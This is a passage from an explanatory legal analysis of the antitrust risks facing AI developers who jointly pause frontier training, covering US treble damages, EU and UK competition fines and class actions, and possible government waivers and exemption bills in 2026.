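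The Court also described the policy dispute over contribution. Supporters said sharing the damages was fairer and might encourage a defendant to produce evidence against the others. Opponents thought companies would be more hesitant to join a conspiracy if any one of them might have to pay all the damages, a risk they compared to "Russian roulette".

Dow Chemical took that risk in a case about the chemicals used in polyurethane foam. Bayer, BASF and Huntsman together settled for about $139 million, but Dow went to trial. In 2013 a Kansas jury found damages of about $400 million. The judge tripled that to $1.2 billion and subtracted the settlements, which left Dow owing about $1.06 billion. Dow settled for $835 million in 2016 while asking the Supreme Court to hear the case.

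This would put particular pressure on SpaceXAI in the slowdown suit. Its link to the alleged agreement is a three-word post, but if a jury decided that Musk had joined, the company could owe the losses of everyone who subscribed to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That risk gives it a reason to settle early, despite its small share of the customers. Defendants sometimes reduce this pressure by agreeing to split any judgment, which the law allows.

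A developer could also argue that it was part of a smaller agreement than the one alleged. Three generic manufacturers separately promised AstraZeneca to stay out of the Nexium market until the same date, unless another generic arrived sooner. The First Circuit held that the matching terms did not prove a single conspiracy, because each manufacturer had its own reason to want them. Developers that had each signed only with a shared auditor would cite that ruling to limit the damages they owed.

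The subscribers would respond by citing a case that the First Circuit distinguished. Toy makers agreed with the retailer Toys "R" Us to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs, each on the condition that its competitors did the same. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had conspired with one another. AI developers look more like the toy makers because they say that a pause works only if their competitors also stop.

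### An example with invented figures

Suppose that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and that a six-month pause makes the service worth 10 per cent less than it would have been. They pay $1.2 billion during the pause and lose $120 million, which is trebled to $360 million. If one developer has settled for $30 million, the judge subtracts that after trebling, as the Ninth Circuit has required since *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957), and the remaining developers owe $330 million. Subtracting it before trebling would leave them owing $270 million. Each subscriber would have paid $120 and would get an average of $36, including the settlement money, before lawyers' fees are deducted.

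If the service stays 10 per cent worse, a three-month delay would halve these damages and a year's delay would double them. A long pause might cost customers proportionally more, because missed improvements can build on one another. If the gap widened to 20 per cent in the second half of a year-long pause, the loss before trebling would be $360 million instead of $240 million.

The table also accounts for the chance that each developer would have paused for just as long on its own, in which case the agreement caused its customers no loss. It shows the average value of the trebled claim before subtracting any settlement, and assumes customers could not have switched to a better service.

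| Length of delay | No chance of pausing alone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $180 million | $135 million | $90 million | $45 million |
| 6 months | $360 million | $270 million | $180 million | $90 million |
| 12 months | $720 million | $540 million | $360 million | $180 million |

Lawyers might use averages like these to negotiate a settlement, but a jury would not, because it has to decide whether the agreement more likely than not caused a loss. If jurors think there is a 25 per cent chance that the developers would have paused anyway, they should award the full $120 million for a six-month delay. If they think the chance is 75 per cent, they should award nothing, as in Nexium.

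They could also reach different answers for different companies. Suppose four developers have 2.5 million subscribers each, and the jury thinks only one of them would probably have paused alone. That developer's customers would not count toward the loss, which would fall to $90 million. After trebling and the $30 million deduction, the developers that had not settled would owe $240 million. The developer that would have paused anyway could still have to pay all of it, because it joined the agreement that delayed the others.

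Its own customers might not drop out so easily, because they could have moved to a competitor that kept going. If each of the four developers had a 50 per cent chance of pausing alone, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would have paused is only one in 16. Real decisions would be less independent, since one alarming accident could persuade several companies to pause in the same week.

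## European and British decisions on holding back technology

An AI pause that broke no American law could still lead to fines and damages in Europe, where competition authorities have already punished companies for jointly holding back a technology. In July 2021 the European Commission, the EU's main competition enforcer, fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The case was similar to the one the American car makers settled in 1969, but it ended with a decision by the Commission.

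### The diesel exhaust decision

Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting it with AdBlue, a urea solution. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or travel further between refills. According to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*, the manufacturers held regular technical meetings about the technology. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company could then be fairly sure that its competitors would not clean exhaust much better than the law required.

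*The car emission cleaning cartel*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. The companies had not fixed car prices or divided up customers. But Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements affecting trade between member states, mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The Commission classed the pact as a by-object restriction, so it did not have to prove that any particular car would otherwise have been cleaner. An agreement to pause training would limit technical development more directly than the carmakers' agreement on small AdBlue tanks did.

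The Commission also told the companies that it had no concerns about their cooperation to standardise the opening through which drivers fill the tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and develop software for dosing it. AI developers could probably also agree on a format for safety reports or build shared testing software. The Commission objected to the car makers' conduct because they had, in effect, agreed on a ceiling. A common minimum for safety would leave each developer free to do better, but a pause would limit what its models can do.

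The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the agreement. The law firm Kramer Levin notes that the Commission cut every company's fine by 20 per cent because the case was the first of its kind. AI developers therefore could not count on the same discount.

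All the companies admitted taking part and settled, so no court reviewed the Commission's reasoning. The decision is still stronger evidence than the American consent decree, because the Commission formally found that the companies had broken the law. Customers who sue in a national court can rely on that finding as binding proof.

### The recycling decisions of 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car makers and their European trade association about €458 million. The same day, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten car makers and two trade associations nearly £78 million over much the same conduct. The companies had agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantle scrap cars and not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. Under the British part of the arrangement, companies whose cars exceeded the legal minimum of 85 per cent did not advertise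 it.

Developers might add a similar term to a pause, such as an agreement to publish only whether each model passed a shared safety test, and not its score, to avoid starting another race. The recycling decisions suggest that an authority could treat that term as a violation even if it accepted the pause, because customers could not find out which model was safest.

The authorities also fined the associations through which the companies had coordinated. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, again reported the conduct and avoided both authorities' fines. An industry body that hosted talks about a pause would also risk a fine. The obvious host would be the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety.

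### Proving an agreement from public statements

The subscribers suing in California have to prove an agreement. Article 101 also covers a "concerted practice", in which companies knowingly cooperate without an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting what they paid dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that a court should presume that companies that attended and stayed in the market acted on what they learned there, unless they prove otherwise.

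European judges have been more lenient about public announcements. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that announcing prices to customers in advance did not in itself break the law, and that parallel prices proved coordination only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. But the Commission warns in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a series of public announcements in which companies respond to one another can amount to coordination. Container shipping lines had announced planned price rises in much this way, and in 2016 they promised the Commission to change the practice.

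The September replies to Amodei's essay look like the pattern in the guidelines, except that nobody said how much to slow down. The private talks seem legally riskier. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told one another anything about their training plans during the several weeks Lehane described, the presumption from the Dutch case would apply, and each company would have to show it had ignored what it heard. If they discussed only outside evaluators, the presumption would have little to apply to.

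### Good purposes under Article 101

The developers could not avoid the by-object category by proving that they meant well. In the early 2000s, a government task force recommended cutting the number of beef-processing plants in Ireland. The main processors, which handled about 93 per cent of Irish cattle, planned to remove a quarter of the industry's capacity, with those that stayed compensating those that left. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors only wanted to rescue a struggling industry.

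Companies that agree to a by-object restriction can rely only on Article 101(3), the treaty's own exemption. Before December 2023, it seemed that they might escape Article 101 altogether if the restriction served the public. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably think that lawyers needed the rule to stay independent. The Court later applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. In December 2023, it held that this reasoning cannot save a by-object restriction, in three sports cases that included the dispute over a football Super League.

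Companies must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3). The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit, and not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. In principle, even a by-object restriction can meet these conditions. AI developers could therefore present their safety evidence to a European judge, whereas an American court might refuse to consider it.

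Washing-machine makers with more than 90 per cent of European sales used the exemption for an agreement to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission approved it in a decision published in 2000. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, and would have accepted this as a fair share for consumers even if the buyers had gained nothing. The companies still competed on price and performance, and went on selling more efficient machines. Developers that withheld only models with a particular dangerous ability would be in a similar position, but a halt to all training would stop them from making better models.

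The Commission has since become stricter. Under the 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if the customers who are harmed largely overlap with the people who benefit, and if those customers gain enough to make up for their loss. AI developers could easily show an overlap, since a catastrophe would hurt subscribers along with everybody else. They would find it much harder to show the size of the benefit, because the guidelines require benefits to be concrete and verifiable, and experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a few months' delay would reduce the risk.

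The Dutch competition authority did this kind of calculation in 2013, when energy companies wanted to close five old coal power stations together as part of a national energy agreement. It estimated that electricity customers would pay about €75 million more a year for cleaner air worth about €30 million, and concluded that the plan would probably break competition law. It did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because under the EU's trading system other polluters could use the permits the closed plants no longer needed. An authority might discount the benefits of an AI pause in the same way if laboratories outside it carried on with the same research.

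The guidelines also offer some protection for sustainability standards, and the Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and animal welfare. Developers might argue that it covers AI safety too. But companies must remain free to stay out of the standard or to go beyond it. In addition, either the participants' combined market share must be no more than 20 per cent, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A pause among the leading developers would be unlikely to qualify.

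Until 2004 companies could ask the Commission for an individual exemption, as the washing-machine makers did. The Commission can still declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, though it seems never to have done so. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding from the end of individual exemptions that Europe has no waiver to grant. The Commission also gives informal guidance on new legal questions. In July 2025 it published letters about port operators buying electric equipment together and car makers negotiating patent licences together.

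### What a European fine could cost

The Commission bases a company's fine on its European sales of the products concerned, up to a cap of 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under its 2006 guidelines, it takes up to 30 per cent of one year of those sales, multiplies that by the length of the violation in years and, in cartel cases, adds an entry fee of 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales. The Commission lists agreements to limit output among the most serious violations.

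If a developer that sells €2 billion of AI services a year in Europe joined a six-month pause, and the Commission used 16 per cent for both steps, the developer would owe €480 million. Of this, €160 million would be for the half-year and €320 million would be the entry fee. A three-month pause would still cost €400 million, so a shorter pause would not save developers much. The 10 per cent cap would not help Google, because its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025.

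European leniency would probably work no better for an open pause than American leniency, because the Commission offers it only for secret cartels. The first company to report such a cartel can avoid the whole fine, and later ones can have theirs reduced by up to half.

The Commission cannot fine or imprison individuals, but some member states can, including Ireland, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run much of their European business. Irish law allows up to ten years in prison for cartel offences, which include agreements between competitors to limit output. A defendant there can argue as a defence that the agreement meets the Article 101(3) conditions.

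### British law and the exception for published arrangements

Britain's equivalent of Article 101, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, has almost the same wording, exemption and maximum fine. British courts no longer have to follow new judgments from the EU's Court of Justice, so they could be more lenient than that court was in 2023 towards restrictions that serve the public. In October 2023 the CMA published guidance that lets companies count benefits to everyone in the country when justifying agreements to fight climate change, but it has made no such allowance for AI safety.

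The Enterprise Act 2002 also makes cartels a crime for the individuals involved, with up to five years in prison. The offence covers agreements between competitors to limit supply or production in the United Kingdom, so it could apply to a delayed release there or to a halt in training at London-based Google DeepMind. Since 2014 prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty.

Parliament balanced that change with an exception: individuals commit no offence if their arrangement provides for publication before it takes effect. The notice must name the companies, describe the arrangement and the products it covers, and appear in the *London Gazette*, the government's official journal, or its Scottish or Northern Irish counterpart. This exception, which American law lacks, could matter a great deal to an open pause.

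Executives who announced a pause on social media but did not publish it in the *Gazette* would still have defences. They could show that they did not intend to hide the arrangement from customers or from the CMA, or that they had taken reasonable steps to put it before lawyers for advice. These defences would not protect their companies from fines. Prosecutions are rare, and the only people who have served prison terms for the offence appear to be three executives convicted in 2008 of rigging the market in marine hose, which carries oil between tankers and storage facilities.

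Directors are more likely to lose their positions. The CMA can ask a court to disqualify a director for up to 15 years if their company broke competition law and their part in the violation makes them unfit to run a company. A director who didn't know about the violation can still be disqualified if they should have known, and one who had voted for a pause could hardly claim ignorance.

### Single damages and class actions

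European and British courts award single damages. A 2014 EU directive requires full compensation for victims, including lost profits and interest, but rules out punitive or multiple damages. If a pause cost customers $120 million, as in the earlier example, they would be entitled to that sum plus interest instead of $360 million.

In other ways the rules favour plaintiffs. Courts presume that a cartel caused harm, so if they treated a pause as a cartel, the developers would have to prove that customers had lost nothing, whereas in the Nexium case the buyers had to prove harm. More people can also sue. In *Otis* (2019), an Austrian province that had made housing loans at favourable rates said that a cartel of lift makers had raised building costs and therefore the size of its loans. The Court of Justice held that the province could claim even though it had neither bought nor sold lifts. The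 American farmers who sued over smog might have done better under that rule.

| Rule | United States (federal law) | EU and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Three times the loss, with little interest | The loss, with interest |
| People who bought through another company | Normally cannot claim damages | Can claim whatever part of the loss reached them |
| Proof of harm | The plaintiff must show it | Courts presume that a cartel caused some |
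| Sharing the bill | One defendant cannot make the others contribute | A defendant can make the others contribute |
| Legal costs | A losing defendant pays the plaintiff's; a winning defendant pays its own | The loser usually pays much of the winner's |

British consumers can sue as a group without each signing up. Since 2015, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, has had the power to let one representative sue for everyone affected who lives in the country and does not opt out. An arbitration clause like OpenAI's would do little to prevent this, because British law treats such clauses as unfair to consumers in claims of up to £5,000.

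Collective claims in Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal have had mixed results. A claim against Mastercard on behalf of about 44 million people, first valued at £14 billion, settled for £200 million. In 2024 the tribunal rejected a claim of more than £1 billion against BT over landline prices. Train passengers collected only about £216,000 from a £25 million settlement with a rail company. But in October 2025 the tribunal ruled for iPhone and iPad users who said Apple had overcharged them in its App Store, in a case worth up to £1.5 billion. Apple said it would appeal.

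The Apple case will encourage AI subscribers, who also make small regular payments to large technology companies. But the tribunal was able to compare Apple's commission with what other platforms charged, while subscribers who sued over a pause would need to put a price on a model they never used.

### Agreements made in California

It would not matter to either authority that the developers had made their agreement in America. In the first *Wood Pulp* judgment (1988), producers in North America and Scandinavia argued that they had set their prices outside the European Community. The Court of Justice held that what mattered was where they carried out the agreement, and that they had carried it out in the Community by selling to customers there at those prices. Some of the American producers also argued that US law exempted their export association from antitrust law. The Court answered that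 the exemption did not require them to fix prices, so they could have obeyed both laws. An American waiver that allowed a pause without requiring it would fail as a defence for the same reason.

Because a pause involves withholding a product, it is harder to say where the developers carry it out. But in *Intel* (2017) the Court confirmed that EU law also reaches foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. British law has had a similar test since January 2025. A developer with millions of European subscribers could hardly deny that a worldwide delay would affect those subscribers.

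The CMA can also demand documents from companies abroad. During its recycling inquiry, BMW and Volkswagen challenged its power to demand them from their German parent companies, but in January 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that it could.

A company that pays a fine in one place gets no automatic discount in another. Archer Daniels Midland asked the EU courts to take its American fines into account when they reviewed its European fine for the lysine cartel. The Court of Justice refused in 2006, because the EU was punishing the effects in its own market. Since Brexit, the Commission and the CMA can both fine companies for the same agreement, as they did in the recycling case.

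Customers in different countries would also normally have to sue separately. In *Empagran* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that foreign buyers could not sue in America over a vitamin cartel for losses independent of the cartel's effects there. Subscribers in Paris or Leeds would therefore normally have to sue at home, and developers that settled with American customers would still have to deal with those claims.

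### European officials on the 2026 slowdown

None of this would happen unless the Commission wanted to bring a case, and its president has endorsed the slowdown. On 16 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She relied on the companies' own warnings, according to The Next Web's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), and did not give a date or name the companies she would invite. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Britain, Canada and other countries.

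The Commission's competition officials were less enthusiastic. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that Ribera, the vice-president responsible for competition, responded to the companies' warnings two days before that speech by defending European regulation and pointing out how concentrated economic power had become. Law360 later reported that the EU's antitrust chief had said competition between AI companies mitigates the risk, which is nearly the opposite of the case for a joint pause. Neither official appears to have said whether the September statements broke Article 101.

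The CMA does not seem to have commented on the slowdown. In November the CMA (2026) issued a consumer protection statement about Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had just launched in Britain. It said that companies must not mislead customers or leave out key information when selling AI products. Advertising that hid a slowdown could break those rules, and since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking them too.

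The commissioners decide on fines together, so the Commission is unlikely to punish a pause while its president supports one. But it normally has five years from the end of a violation to act, and a new Commission is due to take office in late 2029. Subscribers could sue without waiting for the Commission to act, because national courts can apply Article 101 themselves.

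## What official assurances would and would not block

An American waiver would not bind foreign authorities or many American plaintiffs. An agency's promise not to sue binds only that agency. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies said that officials had accepted their buying. The Supreme Court answered that even if this was true, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained", because Congress had set a procedure for getting immunity and the companies had not followed it.

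### Letters and guidelines from the agencies

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter, in which the Division says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The company must ask before it acts, so a letter could not cover the September statements. The Division can respond within days, as it did in April 2020 when it cleared five medical distributors that were working with the government to get protective equipment to hospitals. But those companies wanted to increase supply, while a pause would reduce it.

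The Division can still sue later, although it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct that a company had fully disclosed in its request. It can also revise its views. In 2015 it issued a letter clearing a patent policy of the IEEE, an engineers' standards body, and in 2020, under a new head, it qualified that letter.

State attorneys general and subscribers could still sue after the letter arrived, and the letter might help them. The Division normally publishes the request, so plaintiffs would have the developers' own description of their agreement, which the subscribers in California lack. The letter would help the developers if a judge found the Division's reasoning persuasive, especially on whether to apply the rule of reason.

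An FTC advisory opinion works similarly. The commissioners can withdraw it, but they will not pursue a company that gave them all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when they withdrew it. An opinion from FTC staff is weaker, because it does not commit the commissioners. Neither agency's letter binds the other agency.

General guidelines would offer even less reassurance. The agencies took comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors from 23 February to 24 April 2026. ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics think tank, wants them to restore a safe harbour from the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. Under it, the agencies seldom challenged collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. The leading AI developers together hold far more than that, and the old safe harbour never covered agreements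 that were illegal per se. ICLE describes safe harbours as enforcement policy, "not binding legal rules".

Abbott, the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, strongly supports cooperation on AI but would not have the agencies protect a pause. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott 2026), he asks them to protect joint safety testing but exclude naked agreements on output. If new guidelines followed his advice, developers could share tests more confidently and would know that the agencies might still challenge a pause.

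### A waiver from the administration

The "narrow waiver" that Amodei requested in September has no obvious legal basis, because no statute gives the president a general power to suspend the antitrust laws. The administration could promise that the Justice Department would not sue. In 2025 the attorney general sent a similar promise to Apple, Google and other companies, giving up the government's claims against them for continuing to support TikTok after a ban took effect. Only the Justice Department could enforce that ban, but states and customers could still sue AI developers under the antitrust laws.

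A waiver would protect executives better than it would protect their companies. Courts are reluctant to let the government prosecute people for doing what responsible officials told them was legal, so a later administration would find it hard to bring criminal charges, but it could still ask a judge to end the pause. A presidential pardon would cover only federal crimes committed before it was issued, and would not affect civil suits.

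### Protections in existing statutes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act binds private plaintiffs and states, but it would not cover a pause. Companies that notify both agencies of a joint research venture owe only actual damages if they lose. But the act excludes limits on output and most agreements that restrict the members' other research. A halt to training would be excluded as a restriction on research even if the developers released every model they had already built. Developers could register a joint testing programme, but not a promise to stop work when a model fails the tests.

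The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers much more protection. After finding a direct threat to the national defence, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps provide for that defence. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Federal officials chair the meetings and keep a full transcript, and the agreement expires after five years unless they renew it. Companies that follow the agreement's terms have a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state claims, whoever brings them, unless the plaintiff proves that the companies acted in order to violate antitrust law.

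The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies and in 2025 for nuclear fuel. Both agreements were meant to increase production, and the power seems never to have been used to hold back a technology. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that a pause on models capable of serious cyberattacks counts as national defence. Such an agreement is probably the best protection available without a new law, but the president would have to want the pause.

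### The exemption bill of 2026

Members of Congress were working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. In June Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an early version, set out in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Congressional Record* (2026), on pages headed *Senate Resolution 801*, shows that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which keeps it available for a later vote. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

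The drafts came to protect a pause more fully. The June and 13 July texts protected companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying AI. A judge could have read that as covering talks about a pause, but not the pause itself. The 23 July bill covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI. The companies must first send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction, but they don't need approval.

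The bill's exemption applies only if the companies' exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part", is to reduce certain security risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. AI that improves itself counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these. The exemption does not cover preventing job losses or giving society time to adapt, so developers who paused partly for those reasons could lose it.

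The bill would not stop subscribers from suing. The exemption is a defence that the companies must prove, so a judge would often have to let a case go forward until both sides had exchanged evidence about motive. An email about how much money the pause was saving could then help the subscribers win damages. But if the companies proved their purpose, the subscribers would get nothing. The same would be true of state attorneys general, because the bill takes its definition of antitrust law from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, and that definition includes state laws consistent with the federal ones. The bill would not help the companies in the subscribers' lawsuit, because none of them gave notice before the alleged agreement.

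The attorney general could still stop an exempt pause by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI built by countries such as China, so an attorney general could use this provision if they thought a pause would let Chinese laboratories overtake American ones. The companies would then have to resume competing but would not owe damages for having paused. Latta's harsher version removed the exemption if either the attorney general or the FTC decided that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

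The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing and boycotts among the conduct the exemption does not cover. In the bill itself, that list limits only the part about sharing information. A pause with a secret price term would almost certainly fail the purpose test anyway. Whether a boycott would fail is less clear, because the bill does not specify whose AI the companies may agree to limit. If developers and cloud companies cut off a laboratory that refused to pause, they might claim the exemption by proving they cared only about safety. Congress could fix this by applying the list to both parts.

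### Laws that require a pause

A law ordering developers to stop would remove the agreement that a Section 1 case depends on. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it thinks could cause "catastrophic harm". Developers who obeyed such an order would be safe from American antitrust plaintiffs, but only for what the order required. In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), a company the Canadian government had appointed as its wartime buyer of vanadium allegedly used that position to shut out a competitor. The Supreme Court refused to protect the company because no official had told it to exclude the competitor.

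States can also require a restriction on output. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that limited raisin sales to keep prices up, because the Sherman Act does not restrain a state's own policy. But in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal* (1980), it struck down a California rule that made wine merchants charge prices chosen by producers, because no state official reviewed the prices. A state law that made developers obey their own pause committee would probably fail for the same reason.

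A federal order would help developers somewhat in Europe. The American pulp producers lost there partly because US law allowed their conduct without requiring it, whereas developers under an order could argue that they had no choice.

| Assurance | Justice Department | FTC | States | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Holds off until it changes its mind | Free to sue | Free to sue | Free to sue |
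| FTC advisory opinion | Free to sue | Holds off until it withdraws the opinion | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| New joint guidelines | Unlikely to sue over conduct they allow | Unlikely to sue over conduct they allow | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| Executive waiver | Holds off, at least under that administration | Depends on the commissioners | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| Registered research venture | Free to sue, since a pause does not qualify | Free to sue | Free to sue for treble damages | Free to sue for treble damages |
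| Defense Production Act agreement | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Schiff and Banks's bill | Can end a pause that raises risk | Blocked if the companies prove their purpose | Blocked on the same condition | Blocked on the same condition |
| Federal law requiring the pause | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

### Asking the government for a pause

The *Noerr* doctrine lets developers lobby together for any of these measures. The railroads in *Noerr* had campaigned partly through groups that looked independent, and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. A union and large coal companies had allegedly urged the labour secretary to make suppliers of a federal power agency pay a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

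The Noerr-Pennington doctrine does not cover a sham, such as filing baseless objections to every competitor's application just to cause delay. It also does not cover a restraint that companies impose while they lobby, as the Washington trial lawyers found. Developers could draft a law requiring a pause together without telling one another when their next models will be ready.

Protected lobbying can still be used as evidence. In a footnote in *Pennington*, the Court said a judge may admit it to show the purpose and character of other conduct, if its relevance outweighs any unfair prejudice. The subscribers could not win damages for Amodei's request for a waiver, but they could ask the judge to let jurors consider it when deciding what he and his competitors meant by their other statements.

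### The dispute over an exemption

The companies' lobbying became public in September. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had approached members of Congress about whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Altman said the same day that the company need not wait for an exemption. Three days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though the word "sought" in the headline suggests that it did not last. By October the administration had dismissed the companies' wider request as "moat-digging", according to Law360, and Ferguson had already voiced suspicions. No outlet appears to have reported by early December that Congress had passed an exemption.

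Schiff and Banks's bill has broad support, but mostly as a defence against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division in 2025, called the exemption "well crafted". The announcement describes sharing information about stolen models and coordinating defences but does not mention delaying a release, so it is poor evidence that these supporters would defend a joint pause.

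Felstead argued for a narrow mechanism in March, before the dispute began. He said legal uncertainty may have limited cooperation such as the 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models they had already released. He would amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Senate bill gives developers more freedom than he proposed, because it has no time limit, keeps the notices secret from the public and requires no approval.

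On 7 October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The secret notices would worry anyone who shares their suspicion, because the public might never learn what the companies had told the government. A public notice with an end date would address part of that concern, but not the objection that these companies should not decide the matter among themselves.

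Most of the antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed an exemption. Of the seven answers it published, four favoured guidance without an exemption, and two wanted no exemption and did not ask for guidance. One of those two preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers' incentives do not ensure safety. The seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance, but only because explicit coordination without one of them would lead down "a slippery slope".

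One specialist preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. That flexibility would help the agencies correct mistakes but leave developers exposed if officials changed their minds. Guidance would also not stop subscribers from suing, so a developer that mainly fears treble damages would still want a statute. Another specialist thought a business review letter would suit the issue well, but wished for more confidence "that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".
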